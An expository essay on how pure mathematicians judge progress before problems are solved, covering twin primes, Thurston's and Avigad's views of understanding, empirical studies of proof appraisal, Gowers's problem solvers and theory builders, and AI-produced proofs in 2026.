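# How pure mathematicians judge progress on open problems and research programmes

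## What there is to judge before a problem is solved

Pure mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes and other abstract structures for their own sake. Mathematicians settle its questions by proof, a chain of logical steps that leads from agreed assumptions (the axioms) and already proved results to a conclusion. A statement with a proof is a theorem. When mathematicians judge progress, they give credit for much besides theorems and answers to famous questions, often decades before anyone has an answer, and they have customs and institutions for deciding who deserves it.

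A single example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Mathematicians call two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, or 41 and 43, twin primes. One theorem about them is that, apart from the pair 3 and 5, the number between two twin primes is always a multiple of 6. To prove this, mathematicians first observe that both primes are odd, so the number between them is even. Exactly one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, and here it cannot be either prime, because the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself, whose pair is excluded. The middle number is therefore a multiple of both 2 and 3, and so of 6. This proof covers every other pair of twin primes, including pairs too large for anyone to write down.

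The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. In 1849 the French mathematician Alphonse de Polignac published a more general version, in which every even number occurs infinitely often as the difference between two primes. Nobody has proved this for any specific even number.

A conjecture is an unproved statement that mathematicians believe for reasons they can state. For the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, part of the evidence is counting. There are 808,675,888,577,436 such pairs below 10<sup>18</sup>, and they show no sign of stopping. The rest is a heuristic argument, one that makes a statement plausible without proving it. By the prime number theorem, proved in the 1890s, roughly one number in log x is prime near a large number x, where log is the natural logarithm. If p and p + 2 were prime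 independently of each other, both would be prime about once in (log x)<sup>2</sup> tries. They are not independent (for example, p + 2 is odd whenever p is), and G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood worked out a correction that multiplies the estimate by about 1.32. There should then be about 1.32x/(log x)<sup>2</sup> pairs below x, a quantity that grows without limit. At 10<sup>18</sup> this formula gives roughly 769 trillion pairs, about 5 per cent below the true count.

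This agreement is impressive, but it is not a proof. The counts cover only finitely many cases, and the heuristic treats the primes as though they were scattered at random, which they are not. The question is therefore still an open problem, meaning a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered with a proof. In 1912 Edmund Landau told the International Congress of Mathematicians that it was one of four problems about primes that were "unattackable at the present state of mathematics", and all four were still open in 2026. The best current methods sift whole numbers for likely primes. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis 2026) explains that a sieve that let through only primes would need, even for two numbers at a time, information about the primes that is well beyond reach.

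### Deciding without an answer

Other people can check a finished proof, although Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this usually takes months for a major result. An unfinished attack on a problem gives them much less to judge. If somebody proves a statement weaker than the twin prime conjecture, experts can check that proof as strictly as any other, but they cannot check whether it is a step towards the conjecture. Nobody can be sure how close a result is to a proof of the conjecture without knowing such a proof, and the eventual proof may have little to do with the earlier work. Experiment does not help much either. A physicist with half a theory can test its predictions in a laboratory, but a number theorist who finds another trillion twin primes learns almost nothing about how to prove that there are infinitely many.

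Mathematicians have to make decisions about work on a problem before it is solved. The twin prime problem has been in print since 1849, about four working lifetimes. Throughout that time, universities have chosen which number theorists to appoint, editors have chosen which papers on primes to accept, and students have chosen supervisors and subjects. A student can lose five years to a method that leads nowhere. If the profession had rewarded only solutions, nobody would yet have been rewarded for work on twin primes, and it is hard to see who would have kept working on them.

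For a long time mathematicians could make these decisions without being very explicit about their standards. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, gives a plausible explanation in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He lists some of the profession's goals: solving problems, developing theories and techniques, understanding the world, training the next generation, adding to a shared body of knowledge, and making things of lasting beauty. He argues that progress on any of these has historically tended to bring progress on the others. Someone would invent a technique while solving a hard problem, other people would develop it, teach it to students and write textbooks, and the theory would turn out to have uses elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use problem solving as a proxy for all these goals without spelling out the others. But while a problem remains open, progress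 on the other goals is nearly all there is to judge.

### Who judges, and how

The most formal judges are referees. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more specialists, usually anonymous to the author, who report on whether the argument is right, whether the result is new, and whether it is interesting enough for that journal. Judging interest involves opinions about progress, since many theorems are correct and new but matter to hardly anyone. Referees are unpaid, and Tao remarks that their work brings little credit and less prestige than proving things, although he regards it as the mechanism that turns individual achievements into collective progress.

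Seminars are quicker and looser. A visitor talks for an hour about recent work to people who know the area, and they interrupt. The audience can find out whether the speaker knows which step is the real difficulty, what goes wrong without a particular assumption, and what the speaker tried first and had to abandon. A referee with only the manuscript may not learn these things. Survey articles work on a longer timescale. Every so often an established specialist describes what is known in an area, which methods led there and what remains open. The author has to choose how much space to give each result, and a theorem may get its own section or only a line in the bibliography. Students form their picture of a subject from such articles, so these choices have a lasting influence.

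In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for a solution to each (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). A prize of this kind does little to reward progress made before a solution. Most other prizes reward a body of work, and the most prominent of these is the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under forty. James Maynard won it in 2022, largely for theorems about the primes, including one showing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than a fixed amount. The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two, was still unproved when he received the medal, as it is today.

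Hiring committees are in a harder position than any of these, because most of their members work in other fields and cannot follow the candidate's papers in detail. They rely on letters from specialists, the standing of the journals, and the names on the papers. David Holmes of Leiden University wrote to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that a name on a paper has traditionally meant that this person had the idea, wrote the text, takes responsibility for it, can answer questions about it, and should have their ability judged by it. Funding panels have the same difficulty, and they must also judge proposals for work that does not exist yet.

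All of these judges rely to some degree on how other mathematicians choose to spend their time. If a number theorist reads a new paper and sees that its main lemma would help with her own problem, her spending the next year building on it is more convincing evidence of the paper's value than any referee's report. For Tao, a result contributes to a field only once other mathematicians have digested it and worked it into their own research, and he stresses that authors cannot bring this about by themselves, however well they write. The last stage, which he calls canonicalization, comes when the result has its best proof instead of its first one and enters the textbooks. He thinks this stage is the slowest and most valuable.

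How much other mathematicians use a piece of work is an imperfect measure of its value. A small field has few potential users, fashion affects what people pick up, and a difficult paper may wait years for a reader willing to work through it. Still, use is the hardest measure to fake, and committees that cannot read the mathematics can at least ask who is using it.

### What earns credit

Mathematicians have names for most of the things they reward before a problem is solved. The most obvious is the partial result, a proved statement weaker than the target conjecture, such as a special case or a cruder bound. A conditional result is a theorem whose proof assumes an unproved conjecture. A technique is a method of proof that works on problems other than the one it was invented for. A reformulation is a new statement that is equivalent to the target conjecture or implies it, and that may be easier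 to attack. A barrier result, which proves that a whole class of methods cannot settle the problem, also counts as progress.

On a larger scale, mathematicians judge frameworks, which are connected sets of definitions and conjectures that explain many known results and predict new ones. They also give credit for posing a good conjecture, and for a new proof of an old theorem if it makes clearer why the theorem is true. A heuristic argument can bring its author a reputation too, though mathematicians disagree about how much credit to give for reasoning that stops short of proof. They also follow, join or abandon whole research programmes. A research programme is a line of work by many people who share aims, methods and conjectures, and it outlasts any one theorem.

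### Proof assistants, and the year 2026

Checking a finished proof has become partly mechanical. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, which resembles a programming language. Lean, begun in 2013, is the one most in the news; Rocq and Isabelle are others. The user writes down definitions (what it means for a number to be prime, say), then the statement, then the proof. The twin prime conjecture takes about a line: for every number N there is a number p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Lean will accept that line as a meaningful statement, but nobody can yet supply the proof. While writing a proof, the user sees which facts are available and what remains to be shown, and enters commands until nothing remains. De Moura (2025), Lean's creator, likens this to a game. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the proof against the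 axioms and definitions and reports an error if a step does not follow, whoever wrote it. Users seldom start from nothing, because a shared library called Mathlib holds many definitions and theorems. For a long proof they may also draw up a "blueprint", a map of the statements and how they depend on one another, so that volunteers can each take on a piece. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes people formalizing the prime number theorem in this way. A program has checked every step of the resulting formal proof, but, as *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out, people still have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they meant, and whether it is new or important.

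In 2026 AI systems began to prove famous conjectures. By the end of November, De Toffoli and Duede could list a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed; OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow; and hundreds of lesser results. Proofs are no longer scarce, but Tao observes that journals, hiring criteria and prizes all developed on the assumption that proofs were scarce.

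## Progress as understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston (1993) argued that theorems and proofs are not the main thing mathematicians produce. Thurston was an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982 and changed how his colleagues think about three-dimensional spaces. He wrote the essay in reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn about speculation and rigour, but most of it addresses the more basic question of what mathematicians accomplish.

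### Thurston's question

Thurston asks, "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" He chooses not to start with the more obvious question of how they prove theorems, because it assumes that there is a single, settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems. He admits that his own question is leading too.

Some of Thurston's evidence comes from how people react to computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, but their proof needed a huge computer calculation. Thurston thinks the controversy that followed arose because people had the answer and still wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. He has also seen beginners print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the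 list. These are his own observations, and he offers no survey of the people who objected to the proof.

He then asks how people understand mathematics, using an example from school calculus. The derivative measures how fast one quantity changes as another does. A mathematician can think of it as a ratio of infinitely small changes, a set of rules for manipulating symbols (x<sup>2</sup> becomes 2x), a precise statement about limits, the slope of a tangent line, a speed, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what one sees when looking at the curve through a stronger and stronger microscope. These all agree, and their differences nearly vanish once somebody writes them out as formal definitions. But they help people think in different ways. A student who knows only the symbol rules can calculate that the derivative is zero at the top of a hill, while one who pictures the tangent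 line can see why it must be. Thurston remembers absorbing each version separately and taking a long time to reconcile it with the others. His list jumps to an entry numbered 37, in the language of advanced differential geometry, because a picture that is clear to one person can intimidate another.

Thurston attributes this variety to the different mental faculties that people bring to mathematics: language, spatial and bodily sense, logic, intuition and metaphor, trained responses, and a feeling for processes that unfold in time. A written paper relies mostly on language and logic, so it leaves out much of what its author understands. One specialist can often explain the idea of a new proof to another in the same area in minutes, with gestures and sketches. The same proof takes an hour in a seminar and 15 or 20 pages in a paper, which other specialists need hours or days to read. Very little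 of it reaches mathematicians outside the area. Thurston thinks most of the audience at an average colloquium, a talk for a whole department, gets little of value.

If Thurston is right, credit for theorems is a poor measure of what mathematicians contribute. He compares them to players on a soccer team, who are not judged only by the goals they score. When a group advances with a collection of ideas, he argues, one member or another will almost inevitably prove the theorems in its path, though it is hard to predict who. Even if one person could prove them all, the theorems would be wasted if nobody else learned them.

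### Two fields

As a graduate student in the early 1970s, Thurston took up foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, roughly as pages divide a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that gives the exact condition for a space to have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject. Mathematicians told him they were advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and they meant it as a compliment.

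Thurston does not think mathematicians left foliation theory because he had exhausted it, since many approachable questions remained. He thinks they left partly because he wrote his papers in a formidable style that relied on background few readers had, and made cryptic remarks where he should have explained. He had also assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove.

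Some years later Thurston proposed what became known as the geometrization conjecture, that every suitable three-dimensional space breaks up into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. He proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds, and this time he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. Every couple of months he sent out notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts. Other parts went the opposite way, and for many parts nobody in the room had the background. He was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew, which left room for others to earn credit. They found new proofs of his theorem and developed new concepts, and the field grew.

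William Thurston concluded that mathematicians had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof of a special case of the geometrization conjecture. He also predicted that nobody would settle the full conjecture by extending that proof. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 by a quite different method, which gradually deforms a space until its geometry becomes regular.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on two cases, and Thurston is describing the effects of his own behaviour. The fields also differed in other ways: Thurston was already famous when he turned to three-dimensional spaces, and the new subject drew in people from about ten existing theories. He also says that mathematicians follow fads. His behaviour may therefore explain less of the difference than he thinks, although he plausibly argues that people do not stay in a field where they can neither follow the proofs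 nor hope to add to them.

### What understanding is

Thurston calls understanding an individual and internal matter, which makes it hard for a hiring committee to judge. In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad (2026) offers a definition that other people can apply. He holds that to understand a piece of mathematics is to have certain abilities to reason with it. For example, a teacher asked what it means to say that a student understands complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply correctly.

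The same test applies to a whole profession. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann defined the zeta function, a formula involving the whole numbers, for complex numbers. Number theorists say that this definition, though it proved nothing itself, made it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. For Avigad, the claim that Riemann advanced understanding is about what number theorists could do afterwards.

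This is different from knowing that a statement is true, as one of his examples shows. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, 2<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup>, and so is their product, 65 = 4<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup>. This always happens. One proof takes a line of algebra:

(a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup>)(c<sup>2</sup> + d<sup>2</sup>) = (ac − bd)<sup>2</sup> + (ad + bc)<sup>2</sup>

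Anyone can multiply out both sides and see that they match, but most people will still have no idea why. The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup>, so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. A short calculation shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so if x and y are sums of two squares, xy is too.

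Both proofs establish the same result, but a reader of the second can do more. The number 65 is also 8<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>, which comes from multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i instead of 3 + 2i. The algebraic identity gives this too when d = −2, but a reader has little reason to try that value. Replacing i with a square root of −2 makes the same argument work for numbers of the form a<sup>2</sup> + 2b<sup>2</sup>.

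Understanding a proof also takes more than checking it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, as well as whether each is correct. Mathematicians often verify a proof line by line and still feel they have not understood it. According to Avigad, they cannot see how somebody might have found the proof, and so cannot find others like it.

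Beauty is harder to separate from understanding. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought that colleagues who call a proof beautiful mean that it enlightens them, and that they avoid saying so because enlightenment comes in degrees. Inglis and Aberdein (2014) tested this in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*. They asked 255 mathematicians, 146 of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four roughly independent dimensions, which the researchers named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" correlated fairly closely with "enlightening" (0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), as Rota would expect. It correlated only weakly with "explanatory" (0.20) and hardly at all with "simple" (0.08), although many eminent mathematicians have equated beauty with simplicity.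 The participants were volunteers and each had a different proof in mind, so these figures concern how mathematicians use the words. Even so, mathematicians seem willing to call a proof beautiful without thinking that it explains much.

Avigad accepts that his definition leaves talk of understanding a concept vague and dependent on context. The definition also gives no way to rank one advance above another. He deliberately ignores who or what has the abilities, so a student, a research community or a neural network could all qualify. Thurston asked about human understanding, so the two could disagree about a technique that a computer program used fluently but no person could follow.

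### Four proofs of one theorem

The best evidence that mathematicians care about more than whether a theorem is true is the value they place on new proofs of known theorems. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists twenty-one things that people might mean by good mathematics, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying existing results, explaining clearly, and having the taste to choose a good question. He then follows one example, Szemerédi's theorem, over seventy years.

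An arithmetic progression is a list of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Some sets of whole numbers, such as the multiples of 100, obviously contain long progressions. Szemerédi's theorem is that any set with enough numbers in it, however irregular, contains progressions of every finite length. A set has enough numbers if, for some fixed fraction δ greater than zero, however small, it contains at least δN of the numbers from 1 to N for infinitely many values of N.

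In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that every set of whole numbers with positive upper density contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, partly because they hoped to learn whether the primes do. Klaus Roth proved the conjecture for progressions of three terms in 1953 with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves. He and many others tried to extend the method to four terms, without full success. Endre Szemerédi returned to direct combinatorial arguments and proved the case of four terms in 1969 and the whole theorem in 1975. Along the way he found his regularity lemma, which shows that any very large network can be approximated by a model of limited complexity. Researchers have since used the lemma throughout graph theory and in computer science.

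Mathematicians now knew that the theorem was true, but the proof was extremely intricate and gave no better estimate of how far one must count before a progression is certain to appear. Within two years Hillel Furstenberg found a second proof using ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He showed how to turn a set of whole numbers into a system that moves from state to state, so that a progression in the set corresponds to the system visiting the same region at evenly spaced times. With this translation he and his colleagues proved versions in higher dimensions and several other generalisations, many of which still had no elementary proof in 2007.

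Around 2000 Timothy Gowers returned to Roth's approach and found that it had stalled because a set can look random under ordinary Fourier analysis and still have an abnormal number of four-term progressions. He defined a stricter test of randomness, built a proof on it, and got far better estimates than anyone had before. A fourth proof grew out of work by Imre Ruzsa and Szemerédi, who had deduced the three-term case from a fact about triangles in networks. Extending this to longer progressions meant working with hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two points, and mathematicians took until the mid-2000s to finish it. The resulting proof used almost nothing about addition, and its methods suited counting patterns in sparse sets.

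None of the four proofs applied to the primes, whose share of the whole numbers shrinks to zero. Ben Green and Tao enclosed the primes in a larger set that behaves like a random one and in which the primes make up a positive proportion. Using ideas from the Fourier, ergodic and hypergraph proofs, they showed that the primes contain progressions of every length. They also used a construction from a paper that Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım had withdrawn because of an unrelated error. Tao takes this as a sign that work can be useful to later, rigorous work without being correct in every detail.

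Szemerédi's theorem was proved in 1975, so the credit that Furstenberg, Gowers and the hypergraph theorists received for later proofs must have been for something other than showing that it was true. A sceptic could answer that mathematicians prized these proofs because each one also led to new theorems. Tao partly agrees. He warns that a field that keeps finding more elegant proofs of its classical results but produces nothing new may in time fail to attract young people. On Avigad's definition of understanding, the two views are close, since new theorems are one sign that people's abilities have grown.

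Tao chose this story knowing how it turned out. He thinks that while a piece of work is new, mathematicians have only an "undefinable sense" that it is "on to something". This raises the question of whether they share that sense.

### Whether mathematicians agree

Thurston's essay is by far the most quoted statement of the view that mathematicians seek understanding, and its four printings have more than 900 citations. In *As Thurston Says?*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor object to how people use it. Thurston was replying to an article that fifteen other well-known mathematicians also answered, and hardly anyone quotes their replies. Hanna and Larvor point out that he was defending his own conduct, not reporting a consensus. They say everybody agrees that understanding is desirable. His more disputable claim is that a community has to understand new ideas before it can check proofs that use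 them, and strictly this applies only to the rare work that goes beyond what its reviewers know. Thurston himself had warned against assuming a uniform practice of proof.

Hanna and Larvor also collect evidence of disagreement. In one experiment, Matthew Inglis and three colleagues showed 109 mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus. Twenty-nine judged it valid and 80 judged it invalid, for three different reasons. Hanna and Larvor caution that some participants may have read quickly or filled in missing steps in their heads. They add that researchers had to search fairly obscure places to find cases like this, and that mathematicians agree about a great deal.

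Judgments of quality vary more. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem on twenty adjectives. The theorem is that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove it, pair each line through at least two of the points with each of the points not on it, and choose the pair that is closest together. If that line contained three of the points, another pair would be closer still, which is impossible. The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection inspired by Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs.

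The participants split into three groups. Fifty-one found the proof attractive, precise and useful; 25 found it useful but neither attractive nor precise; and 36 rated it low on everything, especially beauty. Of all participants, 60.4 per cent rated its aesthetics below the midpoint. Neither their research area nor their career stage predicted their answers.

In a later experiment, reported in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein recruited 203 mathematicians and told about half of them where the proof came from. They analysed the answers of 194. Pure mathematicians who were told the source rated the proof's aesthetics 12.69 on average, on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 10.55 among those who were not. Being told the source made no difference to applied mathematicians' ratings, perhaps because fewer of them know of Erdős's Book. Some of the agreement in prize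 citations may therefore come from mathematicians adjusting their opinions to one another's.

The strongest evidence for agreement comes from a study that asked a narrower question. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) used nine arguments showing that if x<sup>3</sup> − 6x<sup>2</sup> + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They showed 38 mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers two arguments at a time and asked which better explained why this is true. Based on the 760 answers, the rankings from two random halves of the group had a correlation of 0.947. The rankings from the two universities had a correlation of 0.909.

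People are generally better at comparing two things than at scoring one, which probably accounts for some of the difference from the earlier results. The choice of arguments may also have helped. Two of the nine barely count as proofs (one is a picture and the other a numerical calculation showing solutions very near 1 and 4), and these came last. Two others used the same algebra, but the short version in ordinary prose came first of the nine, and the version that spelled out every step in two columns came well below it, even though the researchers had asked participants to ignore how any particular audience would receive an argument. The mathematicians were apparently judging how easily a reader like themselves would understand, which fits Thurston's view of what they want from a proof. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that if so, agreement should be lower for harder proofs in specialised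 subjects, where readers' backgrounds differ more. Prize committees have to compare proofs of different theorems, and none of these experiments tested how well mathematicians agree about that.

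## Problem solvers and theory builders

Two mathematicians can value the same theorem differently because they want different things from mathematics. Timothy Gowers argued in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000) that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems, while others mainly want to build and understand theories. He took his title from C. P. Snow, who had complained in 1959 that scientists and literary people knew little of each other's work.

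Gowers distinguishes problem solvers, who try to understand mathematics so that they can solve more problems, from theory builders, who solve problems in order to understand mathematics better. Most mathematicians see truth in both views, but few agree equally strongly with each. The geometer Michael Atiyah told an interviewer in 1984 that he had hardly ever started from a problem. He said he wandered about, talked to people, noticed connections and followed them up. Paul Erdős left an enormous number of problems and solutions and comparatively little theory. Gowers says the labels describe priorities, since everybody does some of both.

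Gowers thought theory-building subjects were much more fashionable, and that their practitioners often regarded combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and colourings, as peripheral. This affects careers, because people from one culture sit on committees that judge people from the other. He based this view on his own impression, and said he had no complaint about his own career. The prejudice may have weakened since then, as the combinatorialist Endre Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2012.

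### What holds combinatorics together

Gowers defends combinatorics against the common complaint that it is a collection of unrelated results. He accepts Atiyah's point that mathematicians produce far more than anyone can remember, so the results that last are those that later generations can organise and explain concisely. He argues that combinatorics meets this standard and gets its structure from general principles, many of them too vague to state as theorems.

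His main example comes from Ramsey theory. Frank Ramsey proved that, for any k, if every pair of points in a large enough set is joined by a red or blue line, some k of the points must have lines of only one colour between them. R(k) is the smallest number of points that guarantees this. R(3) is 6, but nobody knows R(10).

It is fairly easy to show that about a million points are enough for k = 10. Start with 2<sup>20</sup> points and pick one. At least half of its lines have the same colour, so keep only the points at the other ends of those lines, and repeat. After twenty rounds, the lines from each picked point to all the points picked after it have a single colour. That colour is the same for at least ten of the twenty points, so all the lines among those ten have it. The same argument shows that R(k) is at most 4<sup>k</sup>.

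A lower bound requires showing that a colouring with no single-coloured group of ten exists. Designing one by hand is hard, and in 1947 Erdős had the idea of tossing a coin to colour each line instead. Any ten of 100 points have 45 lines between them, so the chance that all 45 come out the same colour is 2/2<sup>45</sup>, or one in about 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten points from 100, so a random colouring contains, on average, about 0.98 single-coloured groups of ten. If every colouring contained at least one, the average would be at least 1, so some colouring contains none. This proves that R(10) is more than 100, although it doesn't show what the colouring looks like. For general k, the calculation shows that R(k) is at least 2<sup>k/2</sup>, or (√2)<sup>k</sup>.

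Gowers thinks this proof is famous because of what people learned from it, since it is not difficult and has few direct applications. The lesson is roughly that when the best examples seem likely to be evenly spread out, a random choice will probably do well. Suppose somebody wants as many answer sheets as possible for a true-or-false test, with every two differing on at least a third of the questions. Two random sheets differ on about half, and the chance that they differ on less than a third shrinks exponentially as the test gets longer, so the collection can be exponentially large. Gowers says such a problem goes from impossible to almost trivial once one knows the principle.

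The principle also makes proofs easier to remember. Gowers remembers Erdős's proof as "choose the colouring randomly and do the obvious calculations", and could work out the details if needed. He uses this to answer the charge that combinatorics is shallow. A theory builder may call a theorem deep because its proof relies on another major theorem, which relies on a third. Papers in combinatorics seldom have such chains, but mathematicians often could not have found one proof without knowing the principle behind an earlier one.

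### A puzzle that produced a technique

Gowers spent many months trying to find out whether the 4 in the upper bound could be made smaller, or the √2 in the lower bound larger. He was almost embarrassed to admit this, since many colleagues would have called the question a puzzle. He valued the problem of improving the upper bound because the proof above discards most of the points and uses only small neighbourhoods. He thought that a better bound would need an argument about the whole network, and that whoever found one would almost certainly introduce a major new technique.

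This prediction can now be checked against a 2023 proof by Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe that some number smaller than 4 works. Lu and Wang (2026) report in *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers* that a second group turned the method into a simpler induction and reached 3.8, and that Lu and Wang then reached 3.69507. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) describes another group's alternative proof, which also gives better bounds for more than two colours. Gowers was therefore right about the technique, but he seems to have been less right about its character, because the 2023 proof still moves through the neighbourhoods of one point after another.

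The lower bound has been harder to raise. As of September 2026 nobody had improved on √2, but random constructions with some geometry built in have given better lower bounds when the red and blue groups differ in size. Macdonald (2026), in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, describes one by Domagoj Bradač, who chose points at random from a large, carefully structured network. An OpenAI model improved his result a few weeks later.

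### Nuts, birds and frogs

Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) in the 1950s and 1960s, gave the best-known description of the theory builder's attitude. In *Récoltes et Semailles*, a memoir he wrote in the 1980s, he compared a problem to a nut. One can crack it with a hammer and chisel, or soak it in water for weeks and months until the shell is soft enough to open by hand. He preferred soaking, which he also compared to a sea that rises so slowly that nothing seems to happen until it has surrounded a rock.

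If theory building works, the last step is easy because the effort went into finding the right definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls his second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are in place. Grothendieck saw an easy final proof as a sign that the theory was right, whereas a referee who measured achievement by difficulty would find little to praise in Bessis's theorem.

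The physicist Freeman Dyson offered a gentler comparison in his essay "Birds and Frogs" (2009). Birds fly high and enjoy concepts that unify distant parts of mathematics. Frogs live in the mud, enjoy the details of particular objects and solve problems one at a time. Dyson counted himself a frog and thought that mathematics needed both. drossbucket's *two types of mathematician linkdump* (2017) collects several similar distinctions, which do not all coincide. Henri Poincaré separated mathematicians who advance step by step with logic from those who leap ahead by intuition, and either kind might build theories.

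Each side can overlook some kinds of progress. Theory builders look for ideas that explain many results at once, so they can dismiss a hard isolated theorem as merely ingenious. They also tend to notice only the most direct ways one subject helps another, such as a theorem with an immediate consequence elsewhere. Gowers worked for years on Banach spaces, which are infinite-dimensional versions of ordinary space. He says this work taught him ways of thinking that he used in other fields, though he never applied a theorem from it there.

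Problem solvers want to overcome a difficulty and gain a tool they can use on the next one, so they are suspicious of theory that nobody uses. Gowers asks why anyone else should care if somebody spends years understanding a difficult area and does nothing with it. But a problem solver who never learns the theory may miss good problems. Gowers had heard theorists complain that, after they had used all their tools, they were left with a core that was "essentially combinatorics". Such a core would suit a problem solver, who would need a good deal of theory just to understand the question.

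Theory builders can also care less about a list of solutions than outsiders expect. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) imagines OpenAI solving every problem in the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. He thinks that saying this had "solved number theory" would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

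### A theory and a person on both sides

The distinction blurs when someone builds a theory to solve a particular problem. In 1949 André Weil made a set of conjectures about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. Grothendieck and his collaborators developed a theory called étale cohomology largely to prove them. Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest in 1973 by combining the theory with an idea that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 for a different question about numbers. Grothendieck had hoped to deduce it from broader conjectures of his own, and the shortcut disappointed him. Deligne had finished the job by a problem solver's standards, but by Grothendieck's he had done so before the theory was developed enough to make the proof easy.

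Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is hard to classify in another way. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he spent his first eight months of graduate school at Princeton reading theory, then begged his supervisor, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. In his dissertation he proved a special case of the André–Oort conjecture, which concerns points with unusually rich arithmetic on certain geometric spaces. He then took tools from that work into another area, and in 2018, with Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe, he proved a conjecture that Philip Griffiths had made in the 1970s. They also developed o-minimal GAGA, a framework for showing that some spaces built from flexible functions have a hidden, more rigid algebraic structure. Tsimerman and two colleagues finished the proof of André–Oort in 2021.

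Sarnak calls Tsimerman both a problem solver and a theory builder. Tsimerman says of research that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". If Gowers's labels describe aims, Tsimerman is a problem solver who built a theory along the way. A prize committee sees only the work, and can't tell from it whether he aimed to solve problems or to build theory.

### The split in 2026

Mathematicians with these different aims could long share journals and prizes because, as Tao observed, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. AI has made the difference harder to ignore. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that, by August 2026, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come on problems posed by Erdős, the classic example of a problem solver. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment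 of AI in Mathematics* (2026), in which they called solving problems only a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding.

Gowers did not sign, and six days later he gave his reasons in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He agreed with much of the letter, including the point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to a third. He took the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), and saw that these rose by 6 each time. This did not help him prove the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he met them at school.

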